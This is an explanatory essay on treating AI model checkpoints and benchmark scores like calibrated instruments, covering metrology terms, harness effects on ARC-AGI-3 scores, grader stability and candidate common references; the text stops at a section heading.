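# Certifying an AI Model Checkpoint Like a Calibrated Instrument

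## What a calibration certificate says

A calibration certificate is a routine document in metrology, the science of measurement. A laboratory issues one after comparing an instrument, such as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, with a reference whose value it already knows. The certificate records the result, its uncertainty, the reference used and the date. To support these certificates, metrologists link each result to a common reference, quantify the remaining uncertainty, repeat the comparison at intervals, track who has handled the instrument, and check one another's laboratories.

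Developers also publish test results for AI models. They run the tests on a checkpoint, which is one fixed, saved set of a model's weights. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has set, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on them. If somebody attached a certificate to the weights, as a laboratory does with a thermometer, what would a buyer or a regulator learn from it?

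If the certificate followed the metrologists' pattern, a buyer would learn the value of one defined quantity, with its uncertainty, for one checkpoint, under stated conditions on a stated day. The buyer would not learn whether the model is safe or suited to the intended job, but would still learn more than a bare score provides. According to *Fundamental concepts of metrology* (Mari, 2025), what separates a measurement result from an opinion is a "public and transparent statement of reliability", not truth or quality. On this view, a developer who announces that a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests has offered an opinion until the developer also states how far anyone may rely on that figure.

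### The vocabulary

Metrologists take their definitions from the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), which eight international organisations maintain through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The current edition, the third, first came out in 2008. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) page *JCGM Working Group on the International Vocabulary of Metrology* lists a corrected version from 2012 and an annotated online version from 2014.

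A fourth edition of the VIM is close. At JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), in January, the members agreed to put a final draft to a six-month vote. The cover of ISO/IEC's draft *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* gives the voting period as 21 April to 14 July 2026. The fourth edition does not seem to have been published by early December, so the third apparently remains in force.

JCGM's entry *measurand* defines a measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured", which can differ from the quantity actually measured. Suppose somebody wants to know the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the room is at 23 °C. The rod is slightly longer at the higher temperature, so the person has to correct the ruler's reading. Similarly, connecting a voltmeter to a battery lowers the voltage, so the reading is below the open-circuit voltage the person wanted to measure. Both examples come from the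 VIM, and in both the correction can be calculated from physics. They also show why a measurand has to include its conditions, as in "the length of the rod at 20 °C".

An indication is the value the instrument provides, usually a number on a display or the position of a pointer, as JCGM's entry *indication* explains. Nobody has yet corrected this value or stated its uncertainty.

Calibration compares an instrument with a measurement standard. JCGM's entry *measurement standard* defines this as a realisation of the definition of a quantity, with a stated value and uncertainty, used as a reference. Examples include a 1 kg mass with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms and a set of cortisol solutions in human serum, each with a certified value. In English, "standard" can also mean a written specification, while French uses *étalon* for the reference object and *norme* for the document. Many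 AI standards are *normes* that set requirements for a product or an organisation, so they do not provide the *étalon* that calibration needs.

JCGM defines calibration as a two-step operation carried out under specified conditions. In the first step, the laboratory measures standards with the instrument and records the indications. This gives a relation between known values and readings, with uncertainties on both sides. In the second step, the laboratory uses that relation to work out how a later user can get from a reading to a measurement result. People outside the laboratory need this second step because they have only the reading, not the standard. Slides hosted by IMEKO, the International Measurement Confederation, give one earlier definition that relates an instrument's indicated values to the values that standards realise, and another that relates an indication to the result of a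 measurement. The third edition of the VIM combined the two.

Traceability connects one laboratory's standard with everybody else's. JCGM's entry *metrological traceability* defines it as a property of a measurement result that is related to a reference through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds to the uncertainty. The laboratory's reference thermometer has its own certificate from a laboratory with a better thermometer, and so on up to a national institute. *Metrological Traceability* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that only results can be traceable, not instruments or laboratories, although people often speak loosely of "traceable instruments". Sending a thermometer to NIST does not make its later readings traceable unless the user documents the rest of the chain.

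The remaining term is uncertainty, which JCGM's entry *measurement uncertainty* defines as a non-negative number describing the spread of the values attributed to the measurand, based on the information used. Expressed as a standard deviation, it is called the standard uncertainty, u. Laboratories commonly multiply u by a coverage factor k, usually 2, to get the expanded uncertainty U. When k is 2, the interval from U below the measured value to U above it has about a 95% probability of containing the measurand.

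Uncertainty is not the same as error. An error, by the definition in JCGM's entry *measurement error*, is the measured value minus a reference value. It is a single number with a plus or minus sign, and a user who knows it can subtract it. Uncertainty is the doubt left over afterwards. It includes doubt about systematic effects as well as random scatter, so a laboratory cannot get rid of it merely by repeating the same flawed measurement a thousand times. (Laboratories list and combine the components in an uncertainty budget.)

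Metrologists do not fully agree on this definition. Some proposed defining uncertainty in the fourth edition as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". About 900 people attended a webinar on the proposal in July 2025. Of the 450 or so who answered a poll, two thirds were in favour, but half also wanted more justification, and the working group kept the old wording in its draft, as JCGM records. NIST already uses a "doubt" definition in its own quality manual. The choice of definition hardly changes the numbers for a thermometer. It might matter more for an AI model, because a careful tester has doubts that nobody yet knows how to express as a standard deviation.

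### A thermometer and its certificate

In an invented but ordinary case, a laboratory holds a bath at 100.0 °C, according to its reference thermometer, and a customer's thermometer in the bath reads 100.3 °C. The error is 100.3 − 100.0 = +0.3 °C. The laboratory calculates a standard uncertainty of 0.1 °C for that error, so the expanded uncertainty with k = 2 is 0.2 °C. The certificate then has these lines.

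| Line | Entry | What the user does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Digital thermometer, serial number 4471 | Checks that the number matches the thermometer on the bench |
| Measurand and conditions | Error of the reading at 100 °C, probe fully immersed in a stirred bath | Asks whether the intended use is similar enough |
| Reference | The laboratory's reference thermometer, with the number of its own certificate | Follows the chain upwards if the result matters enough |
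| Reference value | 100.0 °C | Sees at what temperature the comparison took place |
| Indication | 100.3 °C | Sees what the thermometer showed before any correction |
| Error | +0.3 °C | Subtracts 0.3 °C from readings near 100 °C |
| Expanded uncertainty | U = 0.2 °C (k = 2) | Attaches at least ±0.2 °C to each corrected reading |
| Date | 3 March 2026 | Decides when to send the thermometer back |
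| Laboratory | Name, signature and any accreditation | Judges how far to trust the other lines |

Suppose the user later puts the thermometer in a vat and reads 100.8 °C. The corrected temperature is 100.5 °C, and the true temperature probably lies between 100.3 and 100.7 °C. The interval should be a little wider, because the thermometer may have drifted since March and the vat may be hotter in some places than in others. The user has no correction for 40 °C, because the laboratory made no comparison there. A thermometer that reads slightly high in boiling water may be exactly right in a warm bath, or off by a whole degree.

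The error does little harm once it is known. If a thermometer reads 0.3 °C too high, its owner can subtract 0.3 °C from each reading. A thermometer with an error of zero and an uncertainty of 2 °C would be much less useful.

The laboratory does not state on the certificate whether the thermometer is good enough, because that depends on the job. A cook who needs the temperature of a pan of jam to within 1 °C can ignore the correction, since the raw reading is probably no more than 0.5 °C out. A chemist who needs the temperature to within 0.05 °C cannot use this thermometer even after correcting the reading, because an uncertainty of 0.2 °C remains.

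JCGM says in a note to its definition of traceability that a traceable result may still have too large an uncertainty for a given purpose and may still contain mistakes. Possolo and colleagues explain that NIST's results apply only to the particular device at the time of its test. Customers may not use them to suggest that similar devices perform alike, that NIST endorses the maker, or that NIST guarantees how the device will perform afterwards. On the same terms, a certificate for a checkpoint would not cover the next checkpoint sold under the same product name, and the developer could not use it to advertise the product as "certified".

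### Five acts that people confuse

Calibration doesn't change the thermometer. It still reads 0.3 °C too high, but its owner now knows that. If a technician then changes a software offset so that the display shows 100.0 °C in the bath, that is adjustment. JCGM's entry *adjustment of a measuring system* warns against confusing the two, and adds that calibration must come before adjustment and usually has to be repeated afterwards. The old certificate records the thermometer's error before the adjustment, so it no longer applies.

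Verification adds a requirement that calibration does not supply. JCGM's entry *verification* defines it as providing objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements. If the specification allows an error of up to 1 °C either way, the thermometer passes comfortably. If it allows only 0.4 °C, the measured error of 0.3 °C is inside the limit, but with its uncertainty the error could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 °C, so the outcome depends on a decision rule fixed beforehand. The term is used more loosely outside metrology. CEOS's *Verification*, from the glossary of the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, repeats the VIM definition and its warning that verification is not calibration, but it also lists a sense in which people assess the reliability of data without the kind of reference that a calibration laboratory relies on.

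Certification is a third party's formal statement that a thing meets specified requirements. Despite its name, a calibration certificate is not a certification in this sense. The laboratory that reported +0.3 °C has not stated that the thermometer meets any requirement. A certifier might use the laboratory's figure as evidence, but the certifier also needs a requirement and has to take responsibility for the verdict.

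Accreditation is an authoritative body's formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent to carry out specific tasks. Possolo and colleagues add that accreditation does not in itself qualify a laboratory to approve any particular product. An accredited laboratory can issue a faultless certificate for a very poor thermometer.

The same confusions can easily arise with AI. Suppose a checkpoint gives usable help with 3% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. Publishing the 3% with its uncertainty is reporting a value. Training the model further to lower the 3% is adjustment, and it produces a different checkpoint that nobody has measured yet. Comparing the 3% with a limit of 5% is verification, and somebody has to justify the 5% limit. A regulator who hears only that "the model has been certified" cannot tell which of these was done.

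### The other "calibration"

Machine-learning researchers use "calibration" differently. They call a model well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Weather forecasters aim for the same thing when they give a chance of rain.

In metrology, calibration is a procedure in which a laboratory measures and documents an instrument's error, so a thermometer that reads wrong can still be calibrated. Machine learning uses the word for how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that attaches 80% confidence to answers of which only 60% are right is badly calibrated, even if that error is documented. When engineers talk of "calibrating" such a model, they usually mean rescaling its confidences until they match its accuracy, which a metrologist would call adjustment.

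The two senses of calibration overlap in one respect. A tester can treat the model's stated confidence as an indication, take the observed frequency of right answers as the reference value, and tabulate one against the other, which resembles the first step of a calibration under the VIM. But this covers only the model's confidence, so a model could be very well calibrated in this sense and still explain how to make a nerve agent to anyone who asked.

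The JCGM's working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025. According to JCGM, one of the main conclusions was that the metrology and AI communities need a shared terminology.

### Checkpoint, deployed system and harness

The thermometer's certificate begins with a serial number. For an AI model, deciding which object this line should identify takes some thought. Something that exists only as data can in principle be measured, since the definition of measurement that Possolo and colleagues take from NIST's quality manual covers the properties of "a material or virtual object".

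A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights, stored in one or more files. Training changes the weights repeatedly, and engineers save copies along the way. A copy that matches to the last digit is the same checkpoint, but one more round of training makes a new one.

Customers rarely use a checkpoint by itself. Through an app, they use a deployed system, which is the checkpoint together with everything that serves it. The operator may store the weights in a coarser numerical format to save memory. Sampling settings control how random the choice of each next word is. A system prompt, which the operator places before the user's text, gives the model standing instructions. Tools let the model search the web or run programs, and filters block some requests and some answers. Any of these can change what the user gets from the same checkpoint. For example, a filter can block an answer that the checkpoint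 would have given, and a search tool can supply a fact that the weights do not contain.

Testing a model requires a harness, which is the software and settings used to present the test items and score the answers. Whoever sets it up decides how to word the questions, whether to show worked examples first, how many attempts to allow, how long an answer may run and what counts as correct. Even choices that look trivial can change the score. For example, if the right answer to an arithmetic problem is one thousand and the model writes "1,000", a harness that accepts only "1000" marks it wrong, while one that strips out commas marks the same answer right.

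"The accuracy of the model", like "the length of the rod", is an incomplete measurand because it leaves out the measurement conditions. A complete one is the share of a specific set of 500 questions that a particular checkpoint answers correctly, in a given harness with given settings. But the buyer usually wants to know how the deployed system will perform on the buyer's own questions. A laboratory can calculate the rod's length at another temperature because it knows how much steel expands per degree, but nobody has equivalent figures for how system prompts and filters change a model's accuracy.

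## Which is the instrument, the model or the test?

When a laboratory calibrates a thermometer, the thermometer is clearly the instrument, but the answer is less obvious for an AI model and its test. People match these two with the objects in a calibration laboratory in at least three ways, and a certificate would mean something different in each.

Usually, the test is the instrument and the model is the object being measured, like a thermometer and a vat. The score is the indication. Terms such as "resolution", "repeatability" and "calibration" then describe the test, and any calibration certificate would belong to it. The checkpoint would get a report of a measured value, like a record that the vat was at 100.5 °C on a certain day.

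A model can also be the instrument. Developers often have one model grade the answers of another, and a hospital might use a model that turns a scan into a probability of disease. Such a model gives readings, and a laboratory can calibrate it, in the metrologists' sense, by comparing those readings with known answers.

The model can also be a measurement standard, like a 1 kg weight. Metrologists call such an object a material measure, and its indication is its assigned value. A laboratory could run a checkpoint with an agreed score through its own harness and suspect the harness if the score came out different. But a checkpoint's score depends on the harness, while a weight has the same mass on every balance, so the assigned score would have to come with a description of the harness. An exact copy of the checkpoint file would not change over time the way a weight can when it gathers dust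 or loses metal.

| Reading | Role of the checkpoint | Terms that fit | What its certificate would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test as instrument | Object on which somebody makes a measurement | Measurand, measured value, uncertainty | A score under stated conditions |
| Model as instrument | Grader or diagnostic classifier | Indication, error, calibration, adjustment | Its errors on cases with known answers |
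| Model as standard | Reference for checking a harness | Material measure, assigned value | The agreed score and the harness it applies to |

### A word test treated as an instrument

Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo made an early attempt to work out the "test as instrument" reading in *Metrology for AI* (2019). They complained that researchers compare two systems on a test without reporting whether the test can detect a difference as small as the one between their scores. Their example was WS353, a 2002 test of how well a system judges word similarity. Between 13 and 16 people rated each of its 353 word pairs from 0 to 10. A system rates the same pairs. Its score is the rank correlation between its ratings and the average human ratings, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

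Welty and colleagues first measured how far the raters agreed with one another, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For WS353 it was 0.59, just under the 0.6 that linguists usually expect of publishable data. The raters hardly agreed at all on some pairs. Ratings for "precedent" and "antecedent" averaged 6.04 but ranged from 0 to 9.5.

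The resolution of an instrument is the smallest change in a quantity that produces a visible change in the reading. To find it for WS353, Welty and colleagues showed new raters two word pairs at a time and asked which pair was more similar, or whether they were equally similar. They did this for 200 combinations. For "computer–keyboard" and "planet–sun", whose WS353 ratings differ by 0.4, 80% of the raters saw no difference. For "baseball–season" and "media–gain", which are 3.09 apart, 92% picked the first. The new raters' verdicts matched the WS353 order 95% of the time once the gap reached 1.8 points, so Welty and colleagues put the resolution at 1.8 on the 10-point scale. About 46% of all comparisons between pairs fall below that gap, so a system that reproduced the full human ranking would be reproducing a good deal of noise.

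They then collected the ratings afresh, twice, and scored four published systems against each set of raters.

| Raters | ESA | TSA | CLEAR | CLEAR+TSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.739 | 0.784 | 0.810 | 0.841 |
| First repeat | 0.643 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.748 |
| Second repeat | 0.563 | 0.635 | 0.642 | 0.670 |

The worst system with the original raters scores higher than the best system with the last group. Anyone who compares a score from the first row with one from the third could rank the systems in the wrong order.

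To check whether the original test could separate the four systems at all, Welty and colleagues correlated each system with each rater individually instead of with the average. The correlations varied widely by rater, from 0.29 to 0.70 for CLEAR+TSA. For each pair of systems, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equally good. The p-values ran from 0.19 to 0.72, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. They concluded that WS353 cannot measure the differences between these systems.

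That conclusion may be a little too strong. The same people rated the words for all four systems, so an erratic rater lowers all four correlations together. Comparing the systems rater by rater would allow for this, but the published figures suggest that the comparison wasn't made that way. The systems also ranked in the same order with all three groups of raters, which would be surprising if they were equally good (though every group rated the same words). Still, the experiment does establish that nobody had known the precision of this instrument, despite its more than 1,500 citations.

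WS353 also lacks a standard with a known value, which a thermometer has and calibration requires. Nobody knows the true similarity of "king" and "cabbage", and the only pair with an obvious true value is "tiger–tiger". Researchers treat the average human rating as the truth, which Welty and colleagues reject as metrologically invalid. There is no other reference, and the average changes when the raters change.

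### A separate profession

*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) compares tests of language models to scientific instruments and calls for a separate profession, "model metrology", to do the measuring. Galileo built his own instruments, as did other scientists for centuries, until the work became too difficult for amateurs and specialists took over. Testing of language models is still at Galileo's stage, because the people who build the models also build the tests, and they are rewarded for impact or for showing that their latest product is superior.

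They also want its members to build a different kind of test. It should cover a concrete task whose limits an expert can describe, and customers should be able to run it with their own rules. It should generate new items each time, because any fixed set of questions eventually ends up in developers' training data.

Generating new items departs from the usual practice in metrology, where a laboratory holds the reference fixed so it can compare today's result with last year's. If the questions change, a two-point drop could come from the model or from harder questions. A tester can partly avoid this problem by fixing the program that writes the questions instead of the questions themselves. The measurand is then the model's average score over all the questions the program could produce, and each run uses a sample of them. But someone still has to show that the program's questions are equally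 hard from year to year, which takes more work than checking that a file of fixed questions has not changed.

### When a model does the measuring

When a model is used as a grader, its method of turning an input into a reading comes from its training data, and another training run may produce a different method that looks just as good. Thermometers mostly don't have this problem, because their makers choose a physical effect, such as the expansion of mercury, and build the instrument around it.

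Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, calls the missing property measurement stability. Take all the models that the same training procedure could legitimately have produced for measuring some quantity. The measurement is stable if any two of them, m₁ and m₂, give approximately equal values for every observation o in every context c where the quantity keeps its meaning:

m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

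Two models with the same low average error can still disagree on individual readings. Suppose one model reads 1 °C high on cold days and 1 °C low on hot days, while another does the reverse. Their mean squared errors are identical, but they differ by 2 °C on every hot or cold day.

Žliobaitė found a milder version of this in real data. Two simple linear models inferred air temperature from different but overlapping sets of chemical sensors. Both were trained on an earlier period and tested on a later one, with a gap in between. They had similar errors, their stated confidence was about equally reliable, and added noise hurt them about equally, so they were interchangeable by the usual criteria. But the difference between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature. Žliobaitė considers this a failure of the measurement itself and holds that nobody may simply declare one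 model right and the other wrong.

This seems too strict for temperature. An ordinary thermometer can supply the true value, so a laboratory could tabulate each model's errors and correct for them, as it would for two thermometers with different faults. If the sensors drifted, the corrections would fail and the laboratory would need to recalibrate. The argument is stronger where no independent reference exists. If two grader models disagree about how harmful an answer is, no instrument can show which is right, and the nearest substitute is a panel of people who may also disagree.

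The study did not involve language models, so applying it to graders is an inference, but the arithmetic still holds. Two graders that each match human verdicts on 90% of answers can contradict each other on up to 20% of them if their mistakes fall on different answers. One might be lenient about chemistry and the other about medicine. A developer who replaces the first with the second could see a model's "harmfulness" score change even though the model has not. A certificate for the model should therefore identify the grader's checkpoint too. Žliobaitė also recommends training several versions of such an instrument and reporting how far they disagree, because testing a single version cannot reveal instability.

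### What the score belongs to

Results on ARC-AGI-3 are unusually clear evidence of how much the harness can matter when the weights stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games from the ARC Prize organisation with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to discover both. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

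ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra got that score in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% in the standard harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

The main difference between the two harnesses is memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the model's predecessor, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the adapted one. At the "low" setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. Moving from the low to the highest setting therefore added 45.2 percentage points in the standard harness but only 0.6 in the adapted one, so the setting's effect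 can't be predicted without knowing which harness was used.

Changing the harness moved the score more than changing the model did. The best score in the standard harness rose by less than eight points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap in score between harnesses was about 30 points for the newer model and 36 for the older one.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes keeping the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and condensing its history. The Decoder reported that the model had scored 7.8% in the official harness, where its reasoning disappeared after every action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark never measures just the model. ARC Prize answered that a standard set-up without any provider's special features keeps the comparison fair.

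Both have a point. A checkpoint does nothing until some software runs it, so neither the 70.3% nor the 100% is a score for the model alone. But comparing two models requires using the same harness for both. The *Results* list has 7.78% for GPT-5.6, from the standard harness, in the same column as 99.95% for GPT-6, from the adapted one. The difference is 92 points. With the standard harness for both, it is about 55 points, which is still very large.

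The measurand of a checkpoint can be written compactly. Let w be the weights, h the harness with all its settings, and D the population of test items. If s is the score on one item, the measurand is

θ(w, h, D) = E[s],

where E is the average over items from D and over the randomness in the model's answers. A published score is an estimate of θ for one choice of all three. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores estimate two different quantities, so it would be a mistake to average them or to treat the gap between them as an error bar.

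h has to include the obvious settings, the memory arrangements, the checkpoint of any grader model, and the rule for which attempt counts, which is easy to overlook. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness in which the model writes out each game's rules as a program and tests it. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, reran every game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score. The resulting 99% depends on both checkpoints and the selection rule, so it could not honestly appear on a certificate for either checkpoint alone.

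The harness h that a certificate should use depends on the reader. Somebody choosing between models needs one harness for all of them, and a buyer needs the harness closest to the product they will use. A regulator worried about a dangerous ability needs the largest θ that any user could reach with any harness, which is harder to get. Testers use the word elicitation for the prompting, tools and extra training that bring out what a model can do. A test can only give a lower bound on that largest θ. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33% on the public games, and it reached 95.35% with the harness of Zeng and colleagues, using the same weights but again with reruns of the weaker games. If the games had been a test for a dangerous skill, a certificate with the lower figure would have been correct for its harness but badly misleading about the risk.

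### Precise scores and what they are called

A score labeled "reasoning" or "word similarity" may measure something else, even if the score is completely specified. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is named for. Physicists rarely need the term, because they can usually define a quantity like temperature independently of any one thermometer. Welty and colleagues had to borrow the idea of validity from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests.

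An answer key gets 100% on an exam, but as Saxon and colleagues point out, that doesn't make it a scholar. Its score would also be perfectly repeatable, as would the score of a model that had memorised the answers. Repeating the exam reduces the uncertainty of the score but doesn't help establish what the score means.

WS353 has a less extreme version of the problem. The original raters gave "Arafat–peace" a 6.73 for similarity. The two words do not have similar meanings, but news stories of the time often mentioned them together. When Welty and colleagues repeated the ratings, the pair scored 1.19. The test seems to have partly measured which words people associated with each other that year.

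The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is about whether a high score shows artificial general intelligence (AGI), so it would remain even if the score were exactly right. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the era of AGI on the strength of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score. ARC Prize called that result a major milestone, but said that a perfect score was never meant as proof of AGI, since the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world.

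Žliobaitė notes that researchers concerned with construct validity expect different legitimate ways of measuring the same thing to agree. If both harnesses measure "the ability to learn an unfamiliar game", a 30-point gap between their scores means that at least one of them measures it badly. ARC Prize avoids the contradiction by using one harness to compare models through the same minimal interface and the other to test how well a model does with its provider's own features. The standard score then depends partly on how well a model keeps notes. ARC Prize thinks it is fair to demand this of a future AGI, but a buyer whose product preserves the model's reasoning anyway may not care about that skill.

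The cautious choice is for the certificate to name only the narrow measurement, such as "score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, standard harness, highest reasoning setting". The certificate then makes no claim about reasoning in general and needs no evidence for one, but it is less useful to most readers. Saxon and colleagues would give up on measuring general abilities and test models on the actual job, so that the tests have what they call ecological validity. They cite Air Canada, which had to pay a customer a bereavement discount that its chatbot had promised against company policy. High scores on general tests did not reveal this problem, but a test built from the airline's own rules might have. The airline could have counted how often the chatbot promised a discount that did not exist, without deciding whether the fault lay in its common sense or its rule-following.

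## Tracing a score back to a reference

Suppose an airline finds that its chatbot promised a nonexistent discount in 3 of 1,000 test conversations, and a rival finds 5 in 1,000 with its own test. These numbers don't show which chatbot is worse, because the rival used different questions and perhaps a stricter grader. Thermometer readings taken in different cities are comparable because each can be traced to the same reference, a property called traceability.

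People who work on AI often use "traceability" to mean good record-keeping. In *Getting the Measure of AI*, written for the UK's national metrology institute, Hoffmann says organisations should check AI continuously, "with traceability and feedback loops". JCGM notes that "traceability" can also mean the history of a sample, a document or an instrument, and prefers the full term "metrological traceability" where readers might confuse the two. A developer may have a complete record of how it trained a model and still have no way to compare the model's score with anyone else's.

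### What the definition demands

A traceable result needs a stated reference, a documented and unbroken chain of calibrations, and an uncertainty for every link. Possolo and colleagues list what the provider of a result must supply to meet these requirements, including a clearly defined property, a full description of the measuring system, and a value with its uncertainty. The provider must also specify the reference as it was at the time of the comparison, and regularly check that both the system and the reference are in order. The user must then judge whether the evidence is good enough.

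Suppose a developer announces that a checkpoint scores 62% on a well-known benchmark, or standard test. The reference would be the benchmark's questions and answer key. The benchmark's name alone does not identify them, because maintainers sometimes repair or remove faulty questions. For much the same reason, JCGM requires the date on which a laboratory used a reference. A developer could easily meet this condition by giving the benchmark's version number and a date.

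The chain usually breaks at the harness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) uses 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Some scores came from consistent in-house tests, but those from outside sources generally came from different harnesses for different models, even on the same benchmark. If nobody has compared two harnesses, a score from one has no documented link to a score from the other, even when the questions are identical.

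Uncertainty is already missing from the answer key. An expert who was 70% sure of an answer and one who was certain both write "B", and the key doesn't record the difference. Possolo and colleagues show that metrologists might instead report that the base at one position in a strand of DNA is adenine with 93% probability, cytosine with 2%, guanine with 4% and thymine with 1%. A benchmark's makers could publish their key in the same form.

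### Scales without an SI unit

A traceability chain has to end at a reference. For a temperature reading, that can be the kelvin, a unit of the International System of Units (SI). Intelligence and harmlessness have no SI unit, but under JCGM's definition the reference can also be a measurement procedure or a measurement standard, and several fields have long relied on these.

Mineralogists use the Mohs scale of hardness, whose reference is a set of ten minerals from talc to diamond. They try to scratch a specimen with each of them and place it between the last one that fails and the first that succeeds. Engineers who test steel use the Rockwell C scale, which exists only through its procedure. A machine presses a diamond cone into the steel with a small force, then a large one, then the small one again, and measures how much deeper the cone has gone. If that depth is d millimetres, the hardness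 is

HRC = 100 − d / 0.002,

so a dent of 0.08 mm gives 60. The machine's forces and depths can be traceable to SI units. The hardness number cannot, because it has no meaning apart from this procedure.

Possolo and colleagues say both scales are ordinal, so the order of the values is meaningful but the differences between them are not. A benchmark score probably deserves the same caution. Moving from 60% to 70% may take much less improvement than moving from 85% to 95%, or more, depending on which questions the makers happened to include.

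The World Health Organization (WHO) defines international units for vaccines, hormones and other biological substances whose effect nobody can calculate from their weight. For each one, it keeps a stock of sealed ampoules from one batch and declares how many units each ampoule contains. The first WHO standard for antibodies against the COVID-19 virus has 250 units of neutralising activity per ampoule because WHO chose that number. When a stock runs low, laboratories in several countries test the old batch and a new one side by side, and WHO uses their results to assign a value to the new batch.

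Hospital laboratories use all these kinds of reference at once. ISO 17511, the international standard for calibration hierarchies in laboratory medicine, allows calibration chains to end at different levels. A glucose result can be traced to the SI, while results for some hormones can be traced only as far as WHO's ampoules. For other tests, the chain ends at a calibrator the kit's manufacturer made for itself, so two manufacturers' kits may well disagree. The Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine (JCTLM) publishes a list of the reference materials, procedures and laboratories that have passed its review. A developer's score on its own private test is like a result from a manufacturer's own calibrator. It can help track one product over time, but it has no connection to anyone else's scale.

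Metrologists have traditionally said that counts are traceable to the number one, but applying this to a benchmark score, which is a count of correct answers, doesn't answer the objection. Possolo and colleagues discuss a technician who finds 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white cells. They write that calling this result traceable to one is as trivial as saying that 63 × 1 = 63. The technician needs a standard for what counts as a neutrophil, such as a varied collection of images with descriptions. A tester likewise needs a standard for what counts as a correct answer, ideally with examples of borderline answers that the scorer should accept or reject.

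An AI score doesn't need an SI unit to be traceable. Rockwell hardness and WHO units work without one because people agreed on a procedure or an object and an institution maintains it. People would have to agree on a reference for AI scores, and an institution would have to maintain it.

### Commutability

A reference must also behave in the measurement as real samples do. Metrologists call this commutability, and laboratory scientists in medicine learned its importance from reference materials that lacked it. Makers of reference materials often freeze-dry blood serum or add substances to preserve it, and these changes affect some measuring methods but not others.

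Suppose two methods measure the same hormone, and method B reads 5% higher than method A on patients' blood but 20% higher on a processed reference material. A laboratory that trusts the material divides all of B's readings by 1.20 to make the methods agree. On patients' blood, B now gives 1.05 / 1.20 = 0.875 of A's value, or 12.5% less. The calibration has increased the disagreement from 5% to 12.5%, even though everyone followed the procedure correctly.

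The VIM calls a reference material commutable if the relation between two methods' results on the material agrees closely with the relation between their results on ordinary samples. For AI, test items take the place of the reference material, real tasks take the place of ordinary samples, and models take the place of the methods. The analogy is imperfect because a method measures a sample, while a model attempts a task. Still, the relation between two models' results on the test items should agree closely with the relation between their results on real tasks.

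The condition can hold even if models score lower on real tasks than on test items. If every model drops by 20 points, a buyer can still use the test to choose between them. If one model drops by 5 points and another by 35, the test could mislead the buyer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. These results show a drop, but not whether it differs between models.

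Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, says that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, seem to optimise harder for benchmarks than other developers. If so, benchmarks understate how far those models lag behind. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that top its index of general capability. That could happen even if the benchmarks were perfectly commutable with real work, provided the standard was high enough. Still, a buyer can't conclude that a model is fit for a job because it ranks at the top of a scale.

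To establish commutability, a tester would have to give several models both the test items and a sample of the real tasks, then compare the two sets of results. The models should come from different developers, because items that produce accurate scores for one developer's models may produce inflated scores for another's. The tester would also have to repeat the comparison as new kinds of model appear. This is expensive because somebody has to grade the real work, and people usually use a test to avoid that expense.

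### Three candidate references

Three existing projects come close to providing a common reference. In July, NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which runs models on data that NIST does not release. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of human work.

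| Scale | Fixed by decision | Assigned by measurement or judgement | Published uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITE | Withheld items, their version number and the scoring formula | The correct answers, such as experts' labels | A 95% interval for each score |
| ECI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150 and the shape of the curve | The difficulty and slope of each benchmark and the position of every other model | A 90% interval for each model except those two |
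| Time horizon | The set of tasks and the success rate, usually 50% | The human working time for each task | An interval that is often a factor of two either way and leaves out doubt about the human times |

#### NIST's withheld data

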